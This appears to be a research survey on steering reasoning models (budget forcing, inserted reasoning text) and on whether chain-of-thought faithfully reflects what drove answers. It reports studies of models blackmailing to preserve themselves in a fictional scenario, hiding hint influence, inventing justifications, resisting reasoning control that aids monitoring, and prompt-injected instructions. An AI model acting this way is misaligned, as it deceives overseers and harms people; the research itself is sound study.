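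| Method | Was there a placebo? (48 cases) | What was it? (20 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| First version of the chain | 71 | 25 |
| Text of the paper in one prompt | 69 | 30 |
| Final chain | 98 | 65 |
| Keyword search, no language model | 94 | 10 |

The keyword search for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" did almost as well as the final chain on the first question. The chain was worth using on the harder second question. The record of each call also showed that nearly all the improvement on the first question came from the paragraph-by-paragraph answers. The reasoning about trial groups, which the researchers had modelled on their own way of reading a paper, contributed almost nothing.

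Editing an intermediate output can also help to locate a fault. In another task, a chain that reported how many participants had stuck to the treatment was right 53% of the time. When the researchers replaced the paragraph the chain had selected with the correct passages and left the answering step unchanged, accuracy rose to 77%, so they worked on the selection step first. The finished chain scored 70%. One change that looked sensible, adding a step to remove redundant paragraphs, lowered the accuracy of one version from 61% to 54%.

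The gains are large, but the researchers always had the right answers and used them to decide which steps needed work. The study is good evidence that visible steps help a developer improve a chain. It doesn't test the situation that matters most to Stuhlmüller and Byun's argument, in which nobody knows the right answer and people have to judge the steps on their merits.

### Does hand-built structure hold back a better model?

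Stuhlmüller and Byun raised the main objection themselves. They wrote that "you could almost always do better through end-to-end training" by any single measure. In computer vision and language processing, systems trained as a whole overtook those that researchers had built from carefully designed parts, a pattern known as the bitter lesson. *Iterated Decomposition* predicted that outcome-based training would eventually "crush" process supervision on performance unless the tools for supervising steps improved. One reader of Ought's essay replied that people might do better to devote their limited supervision to specifying the outcome more carefully rather than to complicated procedures.

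The objection has mostly proved correct about performance. Developers now train reasoning models largely with reinforcement learning, which often rewards correct final answers and leaves the model to work out how to reach them. Tran and Kiela found that such models usually answered questions better in one call than in a fixed chain with the same reasoning budget. A plan written for GPT-3 can hold back a model that would have made a better plan itself. The train chain, for instance, always has the model find the arrival time and then the bus, with no step for checking whether a later train goes straight to the passenger's destination.

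But there are reasons to fix the steps besides accuracy. A company may require a lawyer to approve the list of risks before the model drafts a letter, even if the model would write an equally good letter without stopping. The objection is weak in that case because the step exists to get the lawyer's approval.

### Adding "Wait"

A reasoning model does much of its work inside a single call, where a program that acts only between calls cannot intervene. If the software that runs the model can insert text into the reasoning while the model is generating it, a user can steer that reasoning too, in effect by prefilling in the middle of a reply.

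In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) control how long a model reasons with a method they call budget forcing. Their model writes a special marker when it finishes reasoning. To shorten the reasoning, the software inserts the marker early, so the model has to answer with what it has so far. To lengthen it, the software blocks the marker and adds the word "Wait". In one example, the model counts two r's in "raspberry" and tries to stop. After "Wait", it reads the question again, counts three and corrects its answer.

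Before applying budget forcing, Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on 1,000 questions with reasoning written by a Gemini model. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, the original model solved 26.7%, the fine-tuned model 50.0%, and the fine-tuned model with budget forcing 56.7%. Most of the gain therefore came from fine-tuning, while budget forcing helped the model solve two more problems.

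It was much better at controlling length than asking was. Muennighoff and colleagues define control as

control = (1/|A|) Σ 1[a_min ≤ a ≤ a_max]

where A is a set of test runs, a is the amount of reasoning in a run, and a_min and a_max are the limits set for it. Budget forcing scored 100%, as it should, since the software enforces the limit. Stating a maximum number of tokens in the prompt scored 40%, or two runs out of five, because the model couldn't count its tokens reliably. When the prompt limited the number of steps instead, the model wrote fewer but longer steps and used about as many tokens in total.

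The gains from lengthening the reasoning levelled off after the software had blocked the marker six times, and blocking it too often could send the model into a loop. The choice of word mattered little. With two extensions, the model solved 53.3% of the AIME problems when the word was "Wait", while "Hmm", "Alternatively" and no word at all left the score at 50.0%, one problem fewer.

Later tests of adding "Wait" were less encouraging. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that it sometimes raised accuracy and sometimes lowered it. The model's answer hardly changed on most problems and switched back and forth on others. Longer reasoning appeared to help mostly because cutting the reasoning short lowered accuracy. In *Budget Internalization* (2026), researchers added "Wait" to the reasoning of a small Qwen3.5 model that they had trained under a limit of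 about 4,000 tokens. The model wrote more, but the extra reasoning did not restore the usual gains from thinking longer.

This is compatible with Tsui's finding that "Wait" greatly reduced the self-correction blind spot, because every reply in that experiment contained an error to correct. On ordinary problems, the model is often right already, or can't recognise what it got wrong.

### Putting an instruction into the reasoning

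The word "wait" prompts the model to continue reasoning but doesn't guide what it reasons about. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) describes a way to add more specific guidance without fine-tuning. When a chosen string appears, such as "wait" or the marker that opens the reasoning, a program inserts a prepared sentence after it. If the user asks for a travel itinerary without commas, for example, the reasoning might begin "I should ensure the answer does not use any commas."

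On IFEval, a test of about 500 prompts with requirements that code can check, inserting such sentences raised the accuracy of four open models by 3.0 to 6.7 percentage points over the plain prompt. Simply repeating the requirement in the user's prompt achieved much of that improvement, and the reported advantage of inserting the sentences instead was only 1.9 points.

The effect was larger when instructions conflicted. In another test, the user gives the model a task and some text to work on, and the text contains an unrelated instruction that the model should ignore. The inserted sentence told the model to follow only the instructions in the task. The table gives the percentage of stray instructions that each model ignored:

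| Model | Plain prompt | Reminder in prompt | Sentence in reasoning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-7B | 57.6 | 57.6 | 60.8 | 62.6 |
| R1-Qwen-14B | 34.0 | 38.4 | 38.4 | 41.8 |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 34.8 | 46.2 | 50.2 | 66.4 |
| QwQ-32B | 22.2 | 36.2 | 31.4 | 43.4 |

Using both worked best for every model. Neither was clearly better alone, though the ordinary reminder worked better for QwQ-32B. Even with both, the best model followed a third of the instructions it should have ignored, so a chain that handles untrusted documents needs other protection.

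The inserted text can also change how often a model refuses harmful requests. The R1 models refused fewer than 20% of them by default. When their reasoning opened with "I am a helpful, respectful, and honest assistant", refusals rose by around 40 percentage points. The same sentence had less effect in the middle or at the end of the reasoning, perhaps because the earlier reasoning had already determined the direction of the response. Whether the sentence used "I" or "you" made little difference.

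The researchers suggest that the method works because a reasoning model attends more to its own reasoning than to the user's prompt. Their attention maps fit this explanation but don't establish it as the cause. The method is mostly limited to models that people run themselves, because few commercial providers let users write into the reasoning. The researchers warn that attackers could use such access to get around a model's safeguards.

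### Asking a model to reason differently

A user who can't write into the reasoning can still put instructions about it in the prompt, but in early tests models often didn't follow them. *Your thoughts tell who you are* (2025) asked open reasoning models to begin their thinking with the sentence "I am a large language model." The best two, Qwen3-8B and Magistral-Small, did so on slightly more than half of 198 science questions. Some others put the sentence at the start of the answer instead. *ReasonIF* (2025) found more generally that many models follow instructions in their answers but not in their reasoning.

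The most thorough measurement is in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought* (Chen, McCarthy and colleagues, 2026). The researchers paired ordinary test problems with an instruction about the reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters or discussing a genetics problem without the word "chromosome", to make 14,076 tasks. The 13 models they tested complied between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time, according to OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied 2.7% of the time in its reasoning and 61.9% in its final answers, though the abstract of the conference version gives the reasoning figure as 5%.

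The models generally seemed to interpret the instruction correctly. Their reasoning often included a remark that they were breaking it, but they continued to do so. Larger models complied somewhat more, while longer reasoning and more reinforcement learning reduced compliance. In one small open model, compliance fell more than tenfold during training. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that a newer model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, complied 0.3% of the time when its reasoning ran to 10,000 characters.

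OpenAI welcomes this limit on control because developers read a model's reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and a model that can't avoid a word on request is less likely to be able to disguise a plan. Giving users more control over the reasoning could therefore make it less reliable as evidence for overseers.

These tests mostly concern the wording of the reasoning, but someone building a chain usually cares more about the reasoning's substance. A model that can't keep its reasoning in lowercase may still consider the cheapest route first when the prompt tells it to. Anthropic says worked examples in a prompt shape how Claude approaches similar problems in its thinking, but gives no measurements. The low scores are a reason to check whether a model followed an instruction about its reasoning, but they don't prove that such instructions are useless.

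### Reasoning that won't switch off

Sometimes a user wants the model to reason less. A step in a chain may need to return only a label or a time of day, and reasoning before every such reply costs money. Anthropic found that at medium effort and above, telling Claude Fable 5.2 to answer directly without deliberating did not stop it from thinking, and recommends lowering the effort setting instead. The same effort level can give different performance on different models. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, that model at medium effort matches or beats Opus 5 at high effort on coding and office work. A developer who moves a chain to a new model therefore has to choose the levels again.

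Turning off a model's thinking mode may not stop it from reasoning, as Ariel and colleagues found with Qwen4-Max. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested six models with their thinking modes off or at the lowest setting. DeepSeek-V4-Flash moved its reasoning into the answer, writing out at least some in 99.9% of its replies to open-ended maths questions. Across the five models whose thinking could be fully disabled, a strict instruction to give only the answer raised the share of bare answers from almost none to about 40%, and accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points.

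Accuracy fell more when Lei and colleagues forced four of the models to answer straight away, by prefilling the reply with "The answer is" and an opening bracket. Average accuracy dropped from 83.9% to 74.7% on yes-or-no questions, from 77.7% to 59.9% on multiple-choice questions, and from 83.8% to 32.8% on open-ended ones. Written working helped most when the models had to produce an answer themselves, which fits the idea that they use it for calculation.

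The form of the question had a fairly strong effect on whether the model gave a bare answer. Lei and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B on multiple-choice questions with numerical answers and on rewritten versions of them, with thinking off and no other instruction about reasoning. The model gave a bare answer to 10.5% of the original questions, 62.5% of those that proposed an answer and asked whether it was correct, and none of the open-ended ones. Accuracy was about the same in the first two forms. In the train problem, a step that asks "Does the train arrive by 17:20?" is thus more likely to get a one-word reply than one that asks when it arrives. But a plain "no" gives the next call, and anyone checking the chain, much less information than "17:25".

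## Do the visible steps show what the answer depended on?

The log of a prompt chain contains every prompt and reply, but how well it explains the final answer depends on its faithfulness, the degree to which the stated reasoning reflects what produced the answer. The same is true of the reasoning within a single call.

### Correct, convincing or faithful

A model can give a correct answer with unfaithful reasoning. Suppose it has to find the perimeter of a right triangle whose shorter sides are 5 and 12. It writes that the longest side is 16, then adds 13 to the other two sides and gets 30, which is right. The written steps lead to 33, so the 13 must have come from something the model didn't write down. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this silent error correction in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. Conversely, if a model miscalculates a train's arrival as 17:15 and picks the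 17:20 bus because of it, the answer is wrong but the reasoning may be faithful.

Reasoning can also be convincing without being faithful. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) asked models "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?" Some models systematically answered yes to both or no to both, giving a coherent argument each time. The researchers found preliminary evidence that these models leaned towards yes or no and built the argument afterwards. The rate of these contradictory answers reached 13% among commercial models, but was 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning mode on.

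Barez and colleagues split faithfulness into four conditions. Causal relevance requires that changing a step changes the answer. Causal dependence requires that the answer result from the reasoning, not from something else that the reasoning then justifies. Completeness requires that the reasoning mention every critical factor. Soundness requires that the steps meet accepted standards, such as those of logic. Soundness is an awkward condition for faithfulness, as they partly concede, because a model can reason badly and report that reasoning accurately. Researchers can test the other three by experiment.

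Many people don't test whether the visible steps show what the answer depended on. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify excerpts from 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought, most of them from mid-2024 to mid-2025. In 21.7% of the papers, a method or safety argument relied on the written reasoning as an account of what happened inside the model. This was true of 14 of the 35 medical papers.

### Cutting the reasoning short

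If a model's answer were already fixed before it wrote any reasoning, removing the reasoning should not change the answer. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested this on a 175-billion-parameter assistant model with eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They collected 100 samples of reasoning for each question, cut each sample off after each sentence in turn, and had the model answer from each shortened version. They counted how often the answer matched the one it gave with the full reasoning.

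The score is the area above a curve that plots the share of matching answers against the share of the reasoning kept. A score of 0 means the model would have given the same answer with no reasoning. Higher scores mean the answer depended on more of the reasoning.

In a second test, another model rewrote one sentence of the original model's reasoning to include a mistake, and the original model continued from there. In one question, 30% of a population own a television, 24% of those own at least four, and the task is to find the share of the whole population that owns at least four. The rewritten sentence changed 24% to 20%. The model used the altered figure to calculate 6%, which was not among the options, and then chose 4.67% instead of the correct 7.2%.

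These are the results for five of the eight sets:

| Questions | Score, reasoning cut short | Score, mistake inserted | Accuracy without reasoning (%) | Accuracy with reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 | 43 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 | 43 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71 | 66 |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82 | 84 |
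| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 | 96 |

The reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, but less than 10% of the time on the three science sets. On LogiQA, the reasoning often affected the answer but hardly improved accuracy, so an answer can depend on the reasoning without benefiting from it.

Lanham and colleagues also tested two ways a model's text might conceal useful computation. Paraphrasing the reasoning left accuracy about the same, so the model was probably not hiding information in its choice of words. Replacing the reasoning with dots gave no gain over a direct answer, so the extra tokens alone did not explain the benefit of the reasoning. The second result no longer holds for every model, since Greenblatt's filler tests suggest that some newer ones can do useful calculation while writing text that doesn't describe it.

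### Why a low score is hard to read

Lanham and colleagues found that larger, more capable models scored as less faithful on most tasks. But a capable model may have several routes to the same answer. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model finding the square root of 144 still answers 12 after the line "144 = 12 × 12" is deleted, because it can also recall the answer directly. The deleted line might still describe something the model did. On easy questions with one right answer, a model scores as faithful on these tests only if changing its steps leads it to a wrong answer.

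A model may also notice an inserted mistake and correct it. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) inserted errors into the mathematical reasoning of 13 models. The smallest models lost 50% to 60% of their accuracy when the errors were arithmetic, and larger models lost much less. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) reports that reasoning models mostly withstood such changes, although they reasoned less or more efficiently as a result. A model that writes "that should be 24%, not 20%" and then answers correctly has read the altered step, but it gets the same score as a model that ignored the step.

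High scores are easier to interpret, because if changing a sentence changes the answer, the model used that sentence or at least reacted to it. But Barez and colleagues warn that edited reasoning may be unlike anything the model would write itself, and that this alone could change the answer.

### Hints that go unmentioned

A different kind of test leaves the reasoning alone and changes the question. The researcher adds a hint towards a particular answer, keeps the cases in which the model switches to that answer, and checks whether the reasoning mentions the hint. The result is

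mention rate = (switched answers whose reasoning mentions the hint) ÷ (all switched answers)

Turpin and colleagues introduced tests of this kind in 2023. In one version, they arranged the worked examples in the prompt so that the correct option was always in the same position. According to Barez and colleagues' summary, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked the option in that position, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' explanations never mentioned the pattern and instead gave detailed arguments for the wrong answers.

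Chen and colleagues applied the idea to reasoning models in 2025 by putting an answer in the prompt as a hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In a study by Chua and Evans, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which isn't a reasoning model. Reasoning models therefore seem to mention hints more often, but the rate for the same model varies a lot between tests.

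Lindsey and colleagues traced a model's internal activity during a similar test. The prompt contained a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that passed through the value 0.8 and arrived at 4. The researchers found that it had started from 4 and worked backwards to produce the 0.8.

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, a reply to an earlier version of Barez and colleagues' paper, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that reasoning that leaves out a hint may be only incomplete, not worthless. They first reproduced the usual result with three small models and three types of hint. The reasoning failed to mention the hint in at least 80% of switched answers. They then replaced that reasoning with three dots. In many settings the answer changed more than 20% of the time, and in one it changed 60% of the time, so the reasoning affected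 the answer even though it omitted the hint.

They also generated 128 replies per question and estimated the chance that at least one of k replies would mention the hint:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of replies that switched to the hinted answer, c is the number of those that mention the hint, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance was close to 90% for Gemma-3-4B with 16 replies, but stayed below 50% for the other two models. When the hint was hidden in formatting or metadata, extra replies hardly raised the chance.

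The 90% offers little reassurance to someone who reads only one reply. If each reply mentions the hint 13% of the time, at least one of 16 independent replies will mention it about 89% of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁶), but a person who reads one reply will see no mention of it 87% of the time. The result does support Zaman and Srivastava's narrower point that these models can report the influence of a professor's opinion but usually don't.

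### Regenerating a step

Writing a mistake into a model's reasoning tests how it reacts to text that it might never have produced. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, avoid this by having the model write the replacement. They keep the reasoning up to a chosen sentence, regenerate everything from that point 100 times, and compare the resulting answers with the original ones. The importance of a sentence is

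D[p(answer | sentence replaced) ‖ p(answer | sentence kept)]

where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and "replaced" means that the new sentence has a different meaning. A value of 0 means that the replacement made no difference.

A model may repeat the removed idea a few sentences later, which would hide the effect of removing it. Macar and colleagues therefore keep regenerating until the idea is gone from the whole text. They define a sentence's resilience as the number of attempts this takes.

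They applied the method to a fictional scenario in which a model can protect itself by threatening to reveal a man's affair. The reasoning of models that chose blackmail sometimes included sentences that a reader would naturally take as the motive, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations." In all four reasoning models they tested, these sentences disappeared after one to four attempts to remove them, and removing them had almost no effect on the decision (0.001 to 0.003). Sentences that laid out the plan were harder to remove and had a larger effect. This is good evidence that the sentences about survival did not drive the blackmail, but weaker evidence that self-preservation did not, because it could influence a model without appearing in the text.

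In the same scenario, Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concerns into the model's reasoning. Sentences that were handwritten or copied from other reasoning changed the blackmail rate very little. When the model itself generated a sentence with the intended meaning at the same point, the effect was much larger, and in some cases blackmail stopped entirely. Tests that rely on handwritten edits may therefore underestimate how much a decision depends on the reasoning.

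Regenerating every sentence 100 times takes a lot of computation. In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues propose a way to estimate each step's influence on later text. The number of model runs it needs grows only in proportion to the number of steps.

### How a hint works through the text

Macar and colleagues also traced how a hint affects the answer when the reasoning doesn't mention it. They gave multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a professor's opinion, to a 14-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, and selected 40 questions on which the hint made the wrong answer at least 10 percentage points more likely. For each question, they took one chain of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then gave the model the question without the hint, followed by the first sentence of that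 reasoning, then the first two sentences, and so on, and had it finish each version 100 times.

Researchers pasted reasoning that a model had written with a hint into a prompt without the hint. The more of the reasoning they included, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible. The hint had affected many small choices in the reasoning, such as which fact to recall and whether to reconsider. For example, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often in reasoning written with a hint.

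Macar and colleagues call this nudged reasoning. In Barez and colleagues' terms, the answer depended on the written steps, but the steps were incomplete because they left out what had shaped them. A reader could find every sentence reasonable and still not learn why the model considered those points and not others.

The same thing can happen in hiring. Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview candidates for an IT job whose CVs were identical except for names that suggested different genders and ethnicities. Models almost never mention gender or ethnicity in their reasoning, yet the names affected how often the model brought up particular considerations. Some of these, such as a candidate being overqualified, made it much less likely to offer an interview.

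### Keeping the hint out of a step

A prompt chain can prevent some of this. Suppose a traveller adds "I think it's the 17:20" to the train problem. In a single call, that remark stays in the context while the model works out the arrival time, chooses the bus and writes its answer. In a chain, the program can send the second call only the arrival time and the bus timetable, so the remark can't directly influence the choice of bus.

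Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CASE*, give a formal version of this idea. Write x for the question, y₁ for the reasoning and y₂ for the answer. They call the process faithful if

p(y₂ | x, y₁) = p(y₂ | y₁)

The condition is that the question has no further effect on the answer once the reasoning is fixed. An ordinary chain-of-thought call can't guarantee this, because the model can still read the question when it answers. A chain guarantees it if the second template leaves out the question.

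The condition is stricter than most people would want, because a model that rereads the question to check a detail would violate it. Bu and colleagues found that chains often lose a lot of accuracy when later calls can't reread the problem. Wang, Yao and colleagues instead fine-tune the model and block the answer's tokens from attending to the question. In their tests, this gave better accuracy and faithfulness than deleting the question before the answer. But the reasoning tokens can still attend to the question, so the model's internal representations of them can carry information that isn't in the text, which is all a separate call would receive.

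### Factored decomposition

Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, tested whether isolated contexts help in practice. Earlier decomposition chains mostly aimed at accuracy. Theirs, called factored decomposition, works like this:

1. The model reads the question and writes a list of subquestions. A subquestion can refer to the answer to another one.
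2. The program sends each subquestion that doesn't refer to another answer to a separate call, which receives neither the original question nor the other subquestions.
3. The model receives the answers and updates the list. It can copy, remove or edit subquestions, and it replaces references with the answers they refer to.
4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 until the model writes a marker to show that it has enough information.
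5. A final call receives the original question with all the subquestions and their answers, and chooses the final answer.

For the train problem, the list might begin with "A train leaves at 14:50 and takes 2 hours 35 minutes. When does it arrive?" The next question would be "Buses leave at 20 past each hour. Which is the first bus after [answer 1]?" The program can send only the first question straight away. Once that question is answered, the model replaces "[answer 1]" with 17:25, and the program sends the bus question in a new call.

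Radhakrishnan and colleagues compared this with ordinary chain-of-thought and with one-context decomposition, in which the model writes and answers the subquestions in a single call. They used an assistant model built on the same base as Claude 1.3 and 300 questions from each of four sets. To measure bias, they either suggested a wrong answer in the prompt or used worked examples in which the correct option was always A. They found no mention of these biases in the reasoning they inspected.

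| Measure | Chain-of-thought | One-context decomposition | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers (%) | 86.0 | 85.6 | 81.8 |
| Answers changed by an inserted mistake (%) | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Sensitivity to cutting the reasoning short | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Average change in accuracy under bias (points) | −11.3 | −16.0 | −3.6 |
| Change when the user suggests a wrong answer | −21.3 | −29.1 | −9.2 |
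| Change when the examples are always A | −1.2 | −2.8 | +2.1 |

One-context decomposition did worse than chain-of-thought on the bias test, although inserted mistakes changed its answers three times as often. Writing the reasoning as questions and answers made the model rely more on that text but did not make it less susceptible to the user's suggestion, which remained in the context throughout. When the model answered directly after reading worked examples, the suggestion lowered the model's score by only 16.6 points, less than with either form of single-call reasoning.

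Separating the contexts reduced the loss caused by a suggested answer from 29.1 points to 9.2. Nearly all the evidence that separation helps comes from the suggested answers, because the other bias had little effect on any of the three methods. The researchers attributed the 2.1-point gain to noise.

Factored decomposition was less accurate than chain-of-thought, keeping only about a third of its gain over direct answers with worked examples, which scored 79.7%. Some subquestions made no sense on their own, and the model sometimes asked them again unchanged instead of rewriting them.

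The scores for inserted mistakes can also be read as a sign of fragility. The second call in the train chain has to accept whatever arrival time it receives, which the test counts as faithfulness even though it lets errors through in ordinary use. Isolating the calls makes it easier to see where an error came from, partly because later calls have no way to correct it.

This was one model from 2023. Reasoning models mention hints more often than their predecessors did, so they may gain less from isolation, but their mention rates in Chen and colleagues' tests were still low and could improve a lot.

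### Passing on only what a step needs

*Causal Chain of Thought* (Gjoreski, October 2026) takes isolation further. The method arranges small subquestions in a directed acyclic graph, a diagram of arrows that never loop back, with an arrow from one subquestion to another if the second needs the first one's answer. Each call receives only its own subquestion and the answers that lead directly to it, known as its parents. The probability of a full set of answers is then

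p(a₁, …, aₙ) = Π p(aᵢ | qᵢ, answers to the parents of qᵢ)

where qᵢ is the i-th subquestion and aᵢ its answer. In the ferry problem, the last call would receive 19:05, the time the bus reaches the harbour, along with the ferry timetable. It would not receive the train's arrival time, which least-to-most prompting would still include.

Across a range of reasoning tests, this raised the sensitivity of later steps to earlier ones by an average of 12 percentage points, and by up to 21, compared with the strongest alternative. Accuracy remained competitive. The design should produce some increase in sensitivity, since a call that receives a single number has little other information to use. The more practical benefit is that corrections spread predictably. If someone changes the train's arrival time, the program has to rerun only the steps that depend on it, which the graph identifies.

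Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, measure what a model does when it can still read everything. In this November 2026 framework, a strong language model first works out which earlier steps each step logically needs. The researchers then measure how much the model's predictions depend on those steps (D₂) and how much they depend on the other earlier steps (D₁). The unfaithfulness score is

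D₁ / (D₁ + D₂)

In the ferry problem, the harbour time should follow from the 18:20 bus and the 45-minute journey. If removing an earlier remark about the weather changes the model's prediction of that time, the dependence on the remark adds to D₁.

To check the score, Liu and colleagues gave Qwen3-30B private information and told it not to acknowledge it. When the information was the final answer, the score for the answer step rose from 3.1% to 5.0% on one maths test and from 2.9% to 6.2% on a harder one, but the score for the whole reasoning did not rise. When the information was an outline of the solution, the score for the whole reasoning rose instead, from 26.0% to 32.8% on questions that require combining several facts, but by only about one point on the maths tests. The scores therefore partly indicate where a hidden influence enters.

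The efficiency score is the share of the model's dependence that falls on dead-end steps. On the easier maths test it was 36%, and it fell to 18% when the prompt included an instruction to avoid redundant reasoning. In eight of ten combinations of model and test, deleting the dead-end steps and regenerating the answer changed accuracy by at most half a percentage point.

Neither score was consistently related to whether the answer was right, so checking only the answers tells a reader little about how faithful the reasoning is. The framework is also limited because it relies on another model to judge which steps are needed and measures dependence on earlier steps. If a model took its answer straight from the question and ignored the steps, D₁ and D₂ would both be small, and their ratio would be of little use for detecting the shortcut.

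### What happens inside a call

Suppose a chain passes every sensitivity test, and changing 17:25 always changes the bus. This shows that the second call used the time, but not how the first call produced 17:25 or how the second got from 17:25 to 18:20.

A model's description of a calculation may not match how it did the calculation. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by approximation, adding something near 36 to something near 60, and partly by more exact arithmetic. But it described the method taught in school, adding the digits and carrying the one. If a prompt chain passed on the sum, 95, the chain would depend on it completely, but neither the sum nor the description would reveal the approximation.

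Splitting the work into smaller steps leaves less unexplained in each one, but every call still involves some computation that the text doesn't show. Studying that computation requires access to the model's internal numbers. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026), for instance, identifies concepts that are active both when a model reasons and when it answers directly, removes them, and measures how far the probability of the answer falls. A large fall is evidence that the reasoning and the answer depend on the same concepts. This is closer to what people want from an explanation than evidence that the answer changes when the text does, but someone who can only prompt a commercial model can't run the test.

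### Bias at either end of the chain

In factored decomposition, the model still receives the original question when it writes or revises the subquestions and when it gives the final answer. The remaining 9.2-point loss must have come through those calls, since the isolated calls didn't include the user's suggestion unless a subquestion repeated it.

A biased choice of subquestions is hard to spot. In the hiring example, a chain might include the question "Is this candidate overqualified?" more often for some names than others. Each isolated call could answer its question fairly without receiving the name, and every entry in the log would look reasonable. The nudged reasoning that Macar and colleagues found also works through the selection of what to consider. A chain does make this kind of bias easier to check for. A developer can run only the first call many times with different names, or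 with and without a hint, and compare the lists of subquestions. If every applicant should face the same questions, a person can write the list once.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that, in the final call, the model may disregard subanswers that don't fit its bias. They also found cases in which the subanswers supported more than one option and the model picked one without explaining why.

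Two swaps, adapted from measures by Paul and colleagues that *CASE* also uses, can test what the final call depends on. In the first, the developer keeps the original question and changes the intermediate output. If the arrival time becomes 18:25 and the answer is still the 18:20 bus, the call is getting its answer another way, perhaps by redoing the addition. In the second, the developer keeps the intermediate output and changes the question, for example by adding or removing the traveller's opinion. If the answer changes, the opinion is affecting the final call directly. Both swaps show only what happens on the inputs tested. For a step as simple as choosing a bus, the developer can replace the final call with a few lines of code that return the first departure after the arrival time. Anyone can then read in the code exactly how the answer depends on the 17:25 arrival.

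## What can follow-up questions reveal about an answer already given?

A prompt chain can also work as an interview, in which the user asks a question and then asks why the model gave that answer, whether related facts agree with it, or what it left out. Someone who gets "17:20" for the train problem might ask how the model chose that bus, or ask when the train arrives and compare the two replies. Checking a related fact in this way is good at exposing errors, and is much more reliable than asking the model how it reached its answer.

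### Why an explanation may be a reconstruction

A model asked "Why did you choose that bus?" doesn't look up a record of its calculation. The program sends the original question x, the answer y₁ and the follow-up question q together, and the model writes a new reply:

y₂ ~ p(· | x, y₁, q)

When a follow-up question asks a model to explain its answer, the answer is already in the context, so a plausible justification is a likely continuation whether or not it matches what the model did. The explanation can be accurate, because the model processes the earlier text again and the new tokens can attend to the resulting activations, but nothing guarantees that the reply will describe them. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, explained a sum with the method taught in school after using a different one.

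The model's earlier reasoning may also be missing from the context when the follow-up question is asked. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) questioned models about actions the models had just taken. The standard software for Qwen3.5 and Nemotron-3 removed the reasoning from before those actions, while Kimi K3's kept it. A model that can't read its old reasoning has to work out an explanation from the rest of the conversation, much as a different model would.

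A developer can test whether a model reconstructs its reasons after the fact by pasting in an answer the model never gave and asking why it gave that answer. If the model responds with reasons instead of a correction, it made them up to fit the text.

### Asking about a planted reason

Usually nobody knows why a model gave a particular answer, so nobody can check its explanation. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, got around this by planting a reason. They gave three reasoning models 50 requests such as "List the five greatest scientists of the 20th century." For each request, almost every normal answer included one particular item, in this case Albert Einstein.

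The researchers then wrote a reason for leaving that item out into the model's reasoning and let the model continue. Some reasons were plausible, such as that pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted Einstein's name. Others were extreme, such as that Einstein was human and the model hated humans. Finally, they asked, "Why didn't you mention Einstein?" A reply counted as disclosure only if it gave the planted reason and presented it as the model's own. The figures are percentages:

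| Model | Left the item out, extreme reason | Disclosed it | Left the item out, plausible reason | Disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.6 | 5.1 | 56.4 | 35.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 91.9 | 17.9 | 92.9 | 70.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92.2 | 1.0 | 86.1 | 14.2 |

When the models did not disclose the reason, they typically invented a respectable one, such as wanting a range of scientific fields. Qwen3-235B disclosed plausible reasons four times as often as extreme ones, so an inability to report its reasoning can't fully explain why it left out the extreme ones.

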